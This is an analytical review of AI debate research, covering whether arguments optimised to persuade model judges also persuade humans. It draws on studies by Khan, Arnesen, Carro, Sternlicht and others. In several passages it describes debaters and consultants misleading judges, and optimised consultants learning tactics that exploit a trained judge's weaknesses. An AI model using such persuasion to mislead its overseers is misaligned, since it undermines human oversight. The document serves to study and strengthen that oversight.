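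Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%. Each person had read a different transcript, so this doesn't rule out arguments that would mislead everyone. Pooling can't correct a mistake that all the judges make, but if a misleading argument appeared in only one debate, the people who never read it could have outvoted the person it misled. Several people would have to judge the same debate to separate weak judging from weak transcripts.

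### How often false consultants convinced people

The consultancy results contain some evidence about how much persuasiveness transferred, although Khan and colleagues don't present them that way. Let a be the share of true-side consultants that the judge believes, and b the share of false-side consultants that the judge believes. Half of the consultants defend each side, so

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

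Human judges were 78% accurate, so a − b is 56%. Since a can't exceed 100%, b can't exceed 44%. The error analysis gives a lower limit for b. People were wrong in 22% of consultancies, and in at least 74% of those the consultant was defending a false answer. That is at least 16% of all consultancies, or about 33% of the false-side ones. Selected false-side consultants therefore convinced people between about 33% and 44% of the time.

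GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge was 54%, so consultants arguing the true side convinced it only 8 percentage points more often than those arguing the false side. It sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, as Arnesen and colleagues noted, so false-side consultants must have convinced it at least 86% of the time.

| Consultant defending a false answer | Judge | How often the judge believed it |
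|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 13% |
| Skilled humans (Michael and colleagues) | People | 40% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 33–44% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | At least 86% |

The selected consultants misled people about as often as skilled human consultants did, and far more often than plain GPT-4 did. But they misled people only about half as often as they misled the model that selected their arguments. Their ability to mislead seems to have transferred partially from the model judge to people.

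Selection is only one possible cause, because Khan and colleagues also used a newer model and different judges, and spent a long time on prompts that stopped consultants from conceding. Another explanation for the gap between people and GPT-4-Turbo is that the model tends to agree with any consultant. Arnesen and colleagues found that it agreed with their consultants 72% of the time before any training in persuasion. The high figure for GPT-4-Turbo thus reflects this general tendency as well as arguments tuned to persuade it.

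### Why people got debates wrong

Human judges chose the wrong answer 161 times in the main test. For each mistake, Khan and colleagues read the debate transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and recorded one or more causes.

In debates, the most common cause of judges' mistakes was poor use of evidence by the debater on the true side, which contributed to 67% of them. Often the debater never quoted a passage in the story that would have settled the question. In 26% of mistakes, the debater on the true side failed to answer its opponent properly, and in 26%, the correct answer would have been very hard to prove with quotations. Inattentive judging contributed to 25%. In consultancies, 74% of mistakes arose because the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who had reason to hide it.

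The missing quotations may be partly due to best-of-N selection. The model that chose among the 16 candidate arguments wasn't given the story, so it couldn't detect when all 16 had left out a better quotation.

Khan and colleagues' list of causes has no category for judges persuaded by style, although Michael and colleagues had used one. Khan and colleagues may have seen no such cases, or they may have recorded them under another cause, such as inattention. We can therefore learn little from their analysis about whether people were misled by debating habits that GPT-4-Turbo had rewarded.

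Sixteen of the 21 human judges answered a survey partway through the project, and 81% of them said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also found that best-of-N and rewriting raised the number of verified quotations for every underlying model. If a model judge also rewards verified evidence, persuasiveness may transfer because selecting arguments for that judge also improves them for people. The researchers partly created this shared preference by instructing the judges to trust only verified quotations.

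### GPT-4 with and without selection

Before the main test, the same project ran seven smaller trials with human judges. These trials are relevant to transfer because the first used no optimisation.

| Trial | Debaters | Optimisation | Questions | Verdicts, including consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4-32k | None | 32 | 567 |
| 2 | GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-4 | 16 | 152 |
| 3 | GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-4, with a prompt that encouraged more conflict | 16 | 170 |
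| 4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Rewriting, with eight critiques to choose from | 16 | 336 |
| 5 | GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-4, with either short or long arguments | 32 | 578 |
| 6 | GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-4 and rewriting | 16 | 318 |
| 7 | GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-4 and rewriting; interactive only | 16 | 241 |
| 8 (main test) | GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-16 | 47 | 953 |

Human accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% throughout. It was 88% with the best-of-16 debaters in the main test. On the raw figures, the newer model and selection together raised accuracy by at most 2 points over the first trial, which used unselected debaters, and may have lowered it by as much as 4.

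The trials could still have missed a modest effect. If the verdicts in each trial were split evenly among the protocols, the first trial had about 140 static debates and the main test about 240, which would put the 95% margin on the difference at about 7 points, before allowing for differences between the questions. There was also little room to improve. People with unlimited time to read the stories scored 89% on the wider set of hard questions from which the trial questions were drawn, though Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do better on the stricter selection used in the trials.

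The first trial also affects how to interpret the improvement on Michael and colleagues' results. Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4-32k, and their judges were right in 78% of debates, with no sign that debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues' judges were right in at least 86% of debates with the same kind of debater and no selection, and debate beat consultancy in every trial that compared them. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since 87 debates leave a wide margin of error. The rest must come from the prompts, the judges, the questions or the fixed number of rounds. Debate could beat consultancy with human judges without debaters being optimised against a model judge.

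Changing the model that selected the arguments had no obvious effect on human judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct in the second trial, GPT-4-base in the fifth and GPT-4-Turbo in the main test, and accuracy stayed within the same range. This is weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't affect accuracy, because many other things also changed between trials.

### Three debaters that model judges had rated

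The closest thing to a direct test of transfer is another small experiment in the same project. Khan and colleagues gave human judges two debaters that model judges had rated well below the one in the main test. GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments for all three:

- GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, rated 141
- Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, rated 79
- GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated −60

These Elo ratings predict that Claude 2.1 beats GPT-3.5-Turbo in 69% of debates (a 139-point gap) and that GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 2.1 in 59% (a 62-point gap). If people responded as the model judges did, the gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 should have been larger than the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

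The 519 human verdicts, on 32 questions, didn't follow that pattern. People found the two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and they judged those models' debates less accurately than in any of the GPT-4 trials. But the two weaker models' results were very similar to each other. Khan and colleagues concluded that people would rank the debaters differently from the model judge, and that "humans and LLMs differ in what they are persuaded by".

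That conclusion may be right, but the experiment gives it only limited support. People never saw these debaters argue against each other. Khan and colleagues judged persuasiveness from consultancies, by comparing the judges' accuracy when the consultant was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. In the notation used above, that difference is

a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1

Since the consultant's win rate is (a + b) / 2, the difference is twice the win rate minus 1. It is a fair measure of how well a consultant persuades someone with no opponent present. The ratings of 79 and −60, however, come from debates, so the comparison changes both the judge and the protocol, and either change could cause a debater to lose its lead. Model judges' verdicts on the same consultancies would have separated the two explanations.

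The other measure, judge accuracy in debates between copies of one model, doesn't show which model is more persuasive, because it reflects the advantage of arguing for the correct side. That advantage can be the same for two models even if one would usually beat the other.

Chance could also hide a real difference between the two debaters. If the 519 verdicts were split evenly between the two models and between debate and consultancy, each model had about 130 consultancies. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their win rates would then be about 12 points, so a real difference of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

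The ratings themselves hide disagreement among the model judges, because each is an overall figure for GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. The two weaker debaters never met in the tournament either, but both played plain Claude 2.1, and its results against them allow a rough comparison:

| Model judge | Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 beats plain Claude 2.1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beats plain Claude 2.1 | Implied result when the two weaker debaters meet |
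|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.9% | 42.3% | Claude 2.1 wins 67% |
| Claude 2.1 | 58.5% | 49.7% | Claude 2.1 wins 59% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.9% | 52.7% | Claude 2.1 wins 52% |

The last column is the odds in the second column divided by the odds in the third. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the two debaters performed almost equally, coming 13th and 14th in the full ranking of 20. GPT-4-Turbo ranked them 9th and 16th. The human result is thus close to that of GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the three model judges. The experiment may show that people judge differently from GPT-4-Turbo, but it doesn't show that they judge differently from models in general.

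Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about the effect of optimisation, because the three debaters use different underlying models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest rating, even though the model judge had four times as many candidates to choose from as it did for Claude 2.1.

A coarse ordering of the debaters does seem to carry over from model judges to human judges. Model judges rank GPT-4-Turbo above the other two, and the human results point the same way in both debates and consultancies. The questions were different from those in the main test, but they would have to differ greatly in difficulty to explain the whole pattern. It is still unknown how people would rank the two weaker debaters.

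### How many verdicts a direct test would need

A better test would have the debaters argue against each other, with sides swapped, and ask people who won. To detect a win rate of p, the number of independent verdicts needed is roughly

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The 0.5 beside the 1.96 is the standard deviation of a single verdict when the debaters are equally matched.

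| Match | Win rate predicted from model verdicts | Independent human verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (141) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (−60) | 76% | About 25 |
| Claude 2.1 (79) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (−60) | 69% | About 50 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (141) against Claude 2.1 (79) | 59% | About 250 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 against plain GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77% | About 25 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 against plain GPT-4-Turbo | About 60% | About 200 |

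The last two matches would isolate the effect of selection, because the same model argues on both sides. The 77% is the tournament result with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The two GPT-4-Turbo debaters didn't play each other, so the 60% is an estimate from their results against opponents in between.

Showing that an effect has shrunk takes more verdicts than showing that it exists. If Claude 2.1's true win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo were 60% with human judges, rather than the 69% predicted from the ratings, it would take about 215 independent verdicts to show that 69% is wrong.

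Real verdicts aren't independent, because the same questions and the same judges recur. If one story happens to suit a particular debater, everyone who judges that question is more likely to vote for it. The usual correction multiplies the required number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of verdicts per question and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same question. Suppose there are eight verdicts per question and the correlation is 0.2. The correction is then 2.4, so 250 independent verdicts become 600 real ones, spread over 75 questions.

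Asking more people about the same questions soon stops helping. If verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, 32 questions can give no more information than 160 independent verdicts (32 divided by 0.2), however many people judge them. A similar limit applies to judges, since someone who likes one debater's manner will tend to favour that debater on every question. Swapping the sides reduces the correlation between verdicts on the same question, while showing everyone the same transcript raises it, because they all see the same lucky quotation or blunder.

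The supply of questions was a tighter constraint than cost. A judge who had already seen a story could not judge another question about it, which left Khan and colleagues with 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. Cost doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since the experiment with the weaker debaters used 519 verdicts, enough to test the predicted 69% even if dependence between verdicts had multiplied the required number by ten.

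Later studies made other comparisons. Arnesen and colleagues tested their trained debaters on model judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the study of prior beliefs by Rahman and colleagues, used human judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, and collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions on claims about the disease. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. This comparison measures the effect of adding an opponent, so it does not show how optimising the debater affects human judges.

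### Objections to the claim in the title

When Khan and colleagues announced their results online, one reader objected that the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, states a general law, when the experiments only show what happened in one setting. The reader worried that people working on AI policy might read only the title, and said that changing "leads" to "led" would be enough. Another reader accepted the title because titles have to be short, but thought the abstract was overstated. That reader wanted it to say that the result came from one set of questions, with debaters who had read something that otherwise similar judges had not. One of the researchers agreed to add caveats, and the published abstract names the QuALITY task when it reports the result.

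The claim in the title of Khan and colleagues' paper has the weakest support for human judges. With model judges, they compared 20 debaters and found that accuracy tended to rise with persuasiveness. With human judges, accuracy differed by only a few points among the GPT-4 debaters and was lower for two weaker models. This supports the claim that people judge more accurately when a more capable model debates, but it doesn't show that making a given model more persuasive to a model judge makes people more accurate.

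Another objection was that training models such as GPT-4-Turbo to be helpful and honest may make them worse at defending false answers. Part of the correct side's advantage would then come from this training and might disappear with a model more willing to deceive. The researchers accepted this as a major limitation. They had tried a version of GPT-4 without this training, but it followed instructions too poorly to debate.

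In the discussion, a reader asked about transfer in the opposite direction, with people debating and GPT-4 judging. One of the researchers replied that they had informally tested this by running a GPT-4 judge on the human debates collected by Michael and colleagues. The judge was more accurate in debate than in consultancy and also agreed with the human judges much more often. They left this result out of the paper and gave no figures in the discussion. The debaters had been trying to persuade people, though, so their arguments weren't aimed at a model's weaknesses. The researcher expected debaters who knew that a model was judging to try strange adversarial strategies, and would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

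## How model judges differ from human judges, and judges trained on human verdicts

When a model picks the best of 16 arguments, its choice makes the debater more persuasive to people only if they would have ranked those arguments in a similar order. A simple calculation shows how much can be lost. Suppose that the model's scores and the arguments' effects on people both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. Picking the argument with the highest model score then raises the expected effect on people by

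r × m_N

standard deviations, where m_N is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. For N = 16, m_N is 1.77. If r is 1, the whole gain transfers. If r is 0.5, the gain is 0.88, about what people would get by choosing for themselves from only three candidates. If r is negative, selection makes the debater less persuasive to people.

The relevant correlation is between model and human judgments of arguments for the same answer at the same point in a debate. A model and a person could agree on most finished debates, because the true side usually has better quotations, and still disagree about which of 16 arguments for that side is best. Khan and colleagues didn't show people the rejected arguments, so their trials can't measure this correlation. There is less direct evidence on what sways each kind of judge and how often the two agree about the same texts.

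### Biases in model judges, and whether people share them

Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured long arguments and answers in certain positions, were overconfident, and sometimes believed quotations that had failed the check against the story.

To measure the effect of length, they had Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each write arguments of about 100, 200 and 300 words, and ran a tournament among the six resulting debaters on 291 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, ratings rose with length. They didn't run an equivalent test with human judges. One human trial compared short arguments of 80 to 110 words with long ones of 300 to 350, but all arguments within a condition had the same length range. The trial can therefore show whether people judge long debates more accurately, but not whether they favour the longer of two competing arguments. In the survey of human judges,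 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% saw no difference, so people may well share some of the bias towards longer arguments.

To test the effect of answer position, the researchers showed each debate to the model judges twice, with answers A and B swapped. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its verdicts most often. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when the swap changed its verdict, but in 25% of cases it reversed itself and stayed more than 98% confident.

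The paper is inconsistent about people's position bias. The main text describes it as similar to GPT-4-Turbo's, while the chart caption describes it as minimal in contrast to the models'. In both passages, people's bias was larger when they had no transcript to read. The human figure is weak evidence in any case. Each person read a new transcript, so nobody judged the same debate in both orders, and the bias can only be measured by comparing different verdicts on only 47 questions.

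The confidence results are clearer, because GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts that people had read. It was overconfident in every protocol, while people judging debates were underconfident. Human confidence also helped show which verdicts to trust. In static debates, 65% of human verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. When GPT-4-Turbo judged consultancies, even its most confident verdicts were not especially accurate.

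People are not underconfident in general, though. These judges had practised giving calibrated probabilities, and the interface didn't let them go above 95%. Carro and colleagues report no such practice for the people in their study. After reading a debate, those people gave an average confidence of 68 out of 100 and were right 58% of the time. After a consultancy, their average confidence was 73 and they were right 49% of the time. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so these numbers aren't strictly probabilities, but they don't suggest excessive caution.

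There is also no direct human comparison for the model judges' acceptance of unverified quotations. The closest evidence is Khan and colleagues' error analysis, which found that in 14% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, the person had gone along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence.

One experiment had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates made up only of quotations, only of arguments, or of both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so adding arguments to the quotations mostly helped the debater on the false side. Nobody repeated the experiment with people. If people pay less attention to the arguments than GPT-4-Turbo did, any selection for persuasive arguments is partly wasted on them.

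Some of these biases threaten transfer more than others, because a debater can exploit only what it controls. In best-of-N selection, every candidate for one debater sits in the same position, so a preference for answer A raises all their scores together and hardly affects which one wins. GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions, had such a strong position bias that it always chose A, but the researchers could still use it to select arguments. Overconfidence is also harmless in selection as long as it doesn't change the order of the scores. A debater can exploit length and dubious quotations, though, because it decides how much to write and what to quote. The word limits reduced the length problem but didn't remove it, since an argument of 150 words could still compete with one of 70.

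Model judges in other research have favoured their own text, but Khan and colleagues saw no clear tendency for judges to rank debaters more highly when judge and debater were built on the same model.

People and models may also respond differently to the form of the debate. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate with more rounds. Among the human judges surveyed, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually made up their minds after the first. Letting the judge question the debaters made model judges less accurate but did not change people's accuracy. A debater optimised for a model judge in short debates might therefore learn to put all its arguments into its opening, which could work poorly on people who are still undecided in the third round.

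### How often models and people agree

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of model and human judgements of debate speeches. The researchers used 631 opening speeches, averaging about 600 words, that IBM had collected to evaluate Project Debater, a system built to debate people. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and automated systems produced the rest. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how good an opening it was. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to 23 language models.

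The study measured agreement between models and people in two ways. The first took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person with a model, and checked whether agreement fell. Some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B did slightly better. The second compared each model's scores with the average of the 15 human scores, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two put the speeches in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The better models scored above 0.5. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also did relatively poorly, so more capable models did not always agree better with people.

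Even when a strong model ranked the speeches much as people did, it gave lower scores overall. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, as the annotators did, but gave speeches written by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the annotators' average. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models judge more decisively and so exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches. They also note that averaging the scores of 15 people smooths out extreme opinions, which could explain some of the difference.

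If this pattern holds for debates, model verdicts could rank debaters roughly correctly but overstate the gaps between them. But the ratings were of single speeches on topics such as genetic engineering, with no opponent and no correct answer. Raters were also judging quality, and people can think a speech is good without being persuaded by it.

Combining several strong models didn't bring their scores closer to people's. This may be because the models differ from people in similar ways, so averaging their scores doesn't remove the difference. If so, a researcher who tests a debater on a second strong model could miss a weakness that both models have and people don't.

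For debates with correct answers, there is only the informal test on Michael and colleagues' transcripts, in which GPT-4 agreed with the human judges more often in debate than in consultancy. This is encouraging, but higher accuracy alone would produce much of that result. If two judges are right with probabilities p and q, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

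Khan and colleagues reported debate accuracies of 88% for people and 76% for GPT-4-Turbo, which would give 70% agreement if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated. Their consultancy accuracies, 78% and 54%, would give 52%, though the consultancy figure should be higher if both judges tend to believe consultants. Agreement can therefore rise just because both judges find the truth more often, even if different parts of the transcript convince them. Their rate of agreement when one of them is wrong would be more informative. If people and the model choose the same false answer more often than unrelated mistakes would predict, the same misleading arguments are probably persuading both.

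### People and newer models judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges in October 2026, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. Each statement fits a broader belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to believe that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s than that it banned such flights.

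Two copies of Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. They had no story or other source to quote. In the first round on supersonic flight, the debaters wrote their arguments without seeing each other's. One pointed to Concorde, and the other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Each human judge stated a general belief about the topic, chose one of the two statements, read a single debate, and chose again. About half began with the false general belief. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept the answers of 507.

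The main result is that accuracy among 92 of them rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Among 80 people who went through a consultancy instead, more switched, but in roughly equal numbers each way (16 to the true statement and 18 away from it), and accuracy fell from 51% to 49%.

Part of the 16-point gain is probably luck, since this group's initial accuracy was well below 50%. Two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a smaller but more certain gain, with 58 people switching to the correct answer and 25 switching away from it. In the combined data, the change in accuracy was about 13 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but the margin of error was about 15 points,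 so debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than the gain from debate.

Even after debate, these people were much less accurate than the judges in Khan and colleagues' trials, who were right 88% of the time. The lack of verified quotations is a likely reason. A debater on the false side could deny that something existed, and the judge could not check.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. Their accuracy was 58%, compared with 51% on the question they had answered beforehand, which was not a significant improvement.

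The model judges went through the same steps under two conditions. In one, they answered from their own knowledge. In the other, the prompt gave them a true general belief half the time and a false one the other half, to imitate the mix of beliefs among people.

| Judge | Own knowledge: before and after debate | Assigned beliefs: before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85%, 90% | 52%, 53% |
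| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85%, 79% | 52%, 51% |
| GPT-4o | 86%, 85% | 54%, 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92%, 91% | 50%, 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93%, 96% | 53%, 54% |

The gains were significant for GPT-5.2 using its own knowledge and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs. Small open models did worse. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% after debate, which is no better than guessing.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* has a title that overstates these results. Some models did improve, and the larger ones without assigned beliefs ended up far more accurate than people. Those larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues also make this point, and suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information. People had the most to learn, so their larger gain doesn't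 show that they weigh arguments better than models do.

The researchers also tested groups of judges. When they combined people's answers in groups of three, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before debate to 65% after it. With copies of Claude Sonnet 4, increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference. In groups of identical models that discussed the case, judges in the minority abandoned correct views more often than wrong ones (26% and 18% of the time in groups of three). The pattern reversed in groups of different models, though the researchers had also given those models different personas. Adding copies of the same judge therefore seems a poor defence against a debater that has learned to mislead one of them.

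Nobody had optimised Opus 4.5 against any of these judges, so the study shows that a general-purpose debater can be persuasive from the start, but it doesn't measure transfer. Carro and colleagues count persuasion among their debater's strengths, citing Durmus and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, who found that larger and more capable Claude models were more persuasive. To measure transfer, researchers would have to optimise a version of Opus 4.5 against one of the model judges and compare how well it and the original persuade people.

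People and models judged debates about the same 100 pairs of statements, and the researchers have released their data. Comparing the existing verdicts debate by debate, and not just their averages, might show whether the same false arguments misled both.

### Giving a model judge human beliefs

Assigning beliefs is one way to make a model judge behave more like a person. In a study of COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues went further and gave model judges human-like personas. Carro and colleagues report that these judges were more accurate than human judges and model judges without personas.

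That makes personas promising as a way to improve judges, but it is a poor sign for using them as stand-ins for people. A good stand-in should make the same mistakes as people, at about the same rate. If a persona removes those mistakes, a debater optimised against it does not learn to handle them, and researchers get no warning about arguments that would fool people.

The judges that Carro and colleagues gave assigned beliefs came closer to human accuracy. Their averages are misleading, however, because half the judges were given the right belief and half the wrong one, so the average would be near 50% if they all simply followed their instructions. A more revealing measure is how often a judge's specific answers matched its general belief. The two matched 67% of the time for people before they read anything, and about 89% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned belief. People hold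 a vague opinion about supersonic aircraft and often answer a particular question against it.

Model judges assigned a false general belief also moved away from it less than people who started with it. After reading a debate, those people's accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%.

This may reflect the prompt more than how the models weigh evidence. The instructions told each judge to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that did not change its view could have been playing its role well. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which is serious for any attempt to create a human-like judge by description alone. A debater trained against such a judge might learn to persuade a stubborn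 character that few real people resemble.

For three small open models, the researchers also added demographic details to the prompt and adjusted the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Combining all the methods produced the intended belief in 79% of cases. Debate didn't significantly raise accuracy for any of these models, whichever method they used.

### Training the judge on human verdicts

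Researchers can also train the judge on human verdicts. In a related experiment, Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 examples from the human debates collected by Michael and colleagues. They removed the human judge's last message because it often revealed which answer the judge preferred.

In one version, the model learned only to output the correct answer, A or B, and it improved to about the level of Claude 2.1. In the other, it learned to imitate the reasoning human judges had written, and its accuracy fell. The researchers think that deliberation is hard for language models and that copying human reasoning kept this model from learning to deliberate efficiently.

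The labels in the successful version were the true answers, so the model was learning to judge correctly rather than to predict human verdicts. Imitating human reasoning made the judge less accurate but might have brought its verdicts closer to people's. The researchers reported only accuracy, both there and when they tried to improve judges with worked examples in the prompt. Four examples with correct answers made GPT-4-Turbo about 6 points more accurate, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as they added more examples.

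In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues used human verdicts directly. They objected that GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, agreed with consultants 72% of the time even though half of them were defending false answers, and that it tended to give extreme probabilities. They planned to use the judge's confidence as the reward, and a judge that is almost certain about everything can give speeches of different quality nearly the same reward.

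They therefore trained GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, covering debates and consultancies. The model learned to write out a confidence level, but the researchers got better results by reading the probability it gave to each debater's name. After training, these probabilities were spread more evenly instead of clustering near 0 and 1, and the judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts.

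The human data may have helped by showing the model many arguments that persuaded it but not people, which are the most useful kind of example for training a stand-in for human judges. Many of the transcripts from Khan and colleagues contained arguments that GPT-4-Turbo had selected as persuasive, and people had believed the false-side consultants much less often than GPT-4-Turbo did.

The trained judge's accuracy and calibration don't show that it judged like people. Arnesen and colleagues wanted a good reward signal, so it was reasonable to focus on calibration. To know whether the judge could substitute for people, they would also need to compare its verdicts with human verdicts on new transcripts, especially ones that people had judged incorrectly.

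Training a judge to imitate people can conflict with training it to be accurate. People were wrong in 22% of the consultancies in the main trial by Khan and colleagues. A perfect imitation of them would reproduce those mistakes and reward the consultants who caused them. A judge trained only on correct answers would reward fewer false arguments, but its preferences could differ more from people's. Developers could use an accurate judge to train the debater and an imitation of human judges to check how people are likely to respond.

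### Whether a trained judge stays reliable as the debater changes

A judge trained on human verdicts learns from a particular set of transcripts. Optimisation then produces arguments unlike those transcripts and favours the ones the judge scores highly. People would find some of these persuasive too, but the judge overestimates the effect of others on people. The correlation r from the start of this section can therefore fall during optimisation, even if it was high on the original transcripts.

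The experiment by Arnesen and colleagues gives a hint that a change of debater alone can make a model judge less reliable. The judge had been trained on consultancies in which the consultant was a person or GPT-4-Turbo, and they never retrained it on transcripts from their own models. They wanted it to side with consultants about half the time, but it sided with their first consultant, built on the much smaller Llama3-8B, only 36% of the time. They suspect that this consultant was less skilled or that its writing was unfamiliar to the judge. If unfamiliarity was the cause, the judge was already a doubtful guide to human verdicts before optimisation began.

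After optimisation, they also showed the results to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. The two judges' win rates for debaters from different stages of training had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so one judge's win rates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the other's. The consultants seem to have learned tactics that worked mainly on the trained judge, while the debaters improved by both judges' verdicts.

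This is good news for debate, but it doesn't test human judges. Both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses. A correlation across a handful of training stages mostly shows that the debaters improved over time by both judges' verdicts. It would remain high if the improvement were only half as large by GPT-4o's verdicts as by the other judge's, or even smaller by human verdicts.

*Debatable Intelligence* has the same problem. Its human ratings of speeches date from the time of GPT-2, and strong models reproduced their order fairly well. Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and five of the best model judges all preferred these to speeches by human experts. The researchers had no human ratings of the new speeches, so the judges' good record on the older ones doesn't tell us whether people would share this preference. They also warn that style may explain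 part of it. GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking.

The obvious remedy, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is to keep showing some of the same debates to people and to the trained judge. This need not take many human verdicts. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 80% of transcripts at the start of training, and the developers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, they would need about 290 independent human verdicts at the start and another 290 at the later check. By comparison, Arnesen and colleagues needed about 10,000 judge verdicts for each round of training.

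A random sample could still miss the arguments that matter most. If a new trick appears in only 5% of debates and always fools the judge, the judge's overall agreement with humans barely changes, but the reward for the trick may be large enough that the debater uses it more often. Developers would do better to collect some of the human verdicts on the transcripts where the judge's confidence in the debater has risen most since the last check. They could then add those verdicts to the judge's training data before the next round of optimisation, so that the data includes examples of people rejecting the trick.

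## Arguments that work on one judge and not on another

In a simple illustrative model, a judge's score for an argument is the sum of three parts: the quality of the evidence, the effect of weaknesses that all judges share, and the effect of weaknesses unique to that judge. Only the first two parts transfer to another judge. Real judges may not work this way.

Suppose evidence accounts for 50% of the variation in a model judge's scores, weaknesses it shares with people for 20%, and weaknesses of its own for 30%. If people's scores split the same way, with separate weaknesses of their own, the two sets of scores correlate at r = 0.7. Picking the best of 16 arguments by the model's score then raises that score by 1.77 standard deviations and people's scores by 1.77r, or 1.24. At r = 0.9, people's scores would rise by 1.59.

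The model's gain of 1.77 divides in the same proportions as the variation. About 0.88 comes from better evidence, 0.35 from weaknesses that people share with the model, and 0.53 from weaknesses that only the model has. A test with people would find a gain of 1.24, but it wouldn't show that more than a quarter of that gain came from the shared weaknesses.

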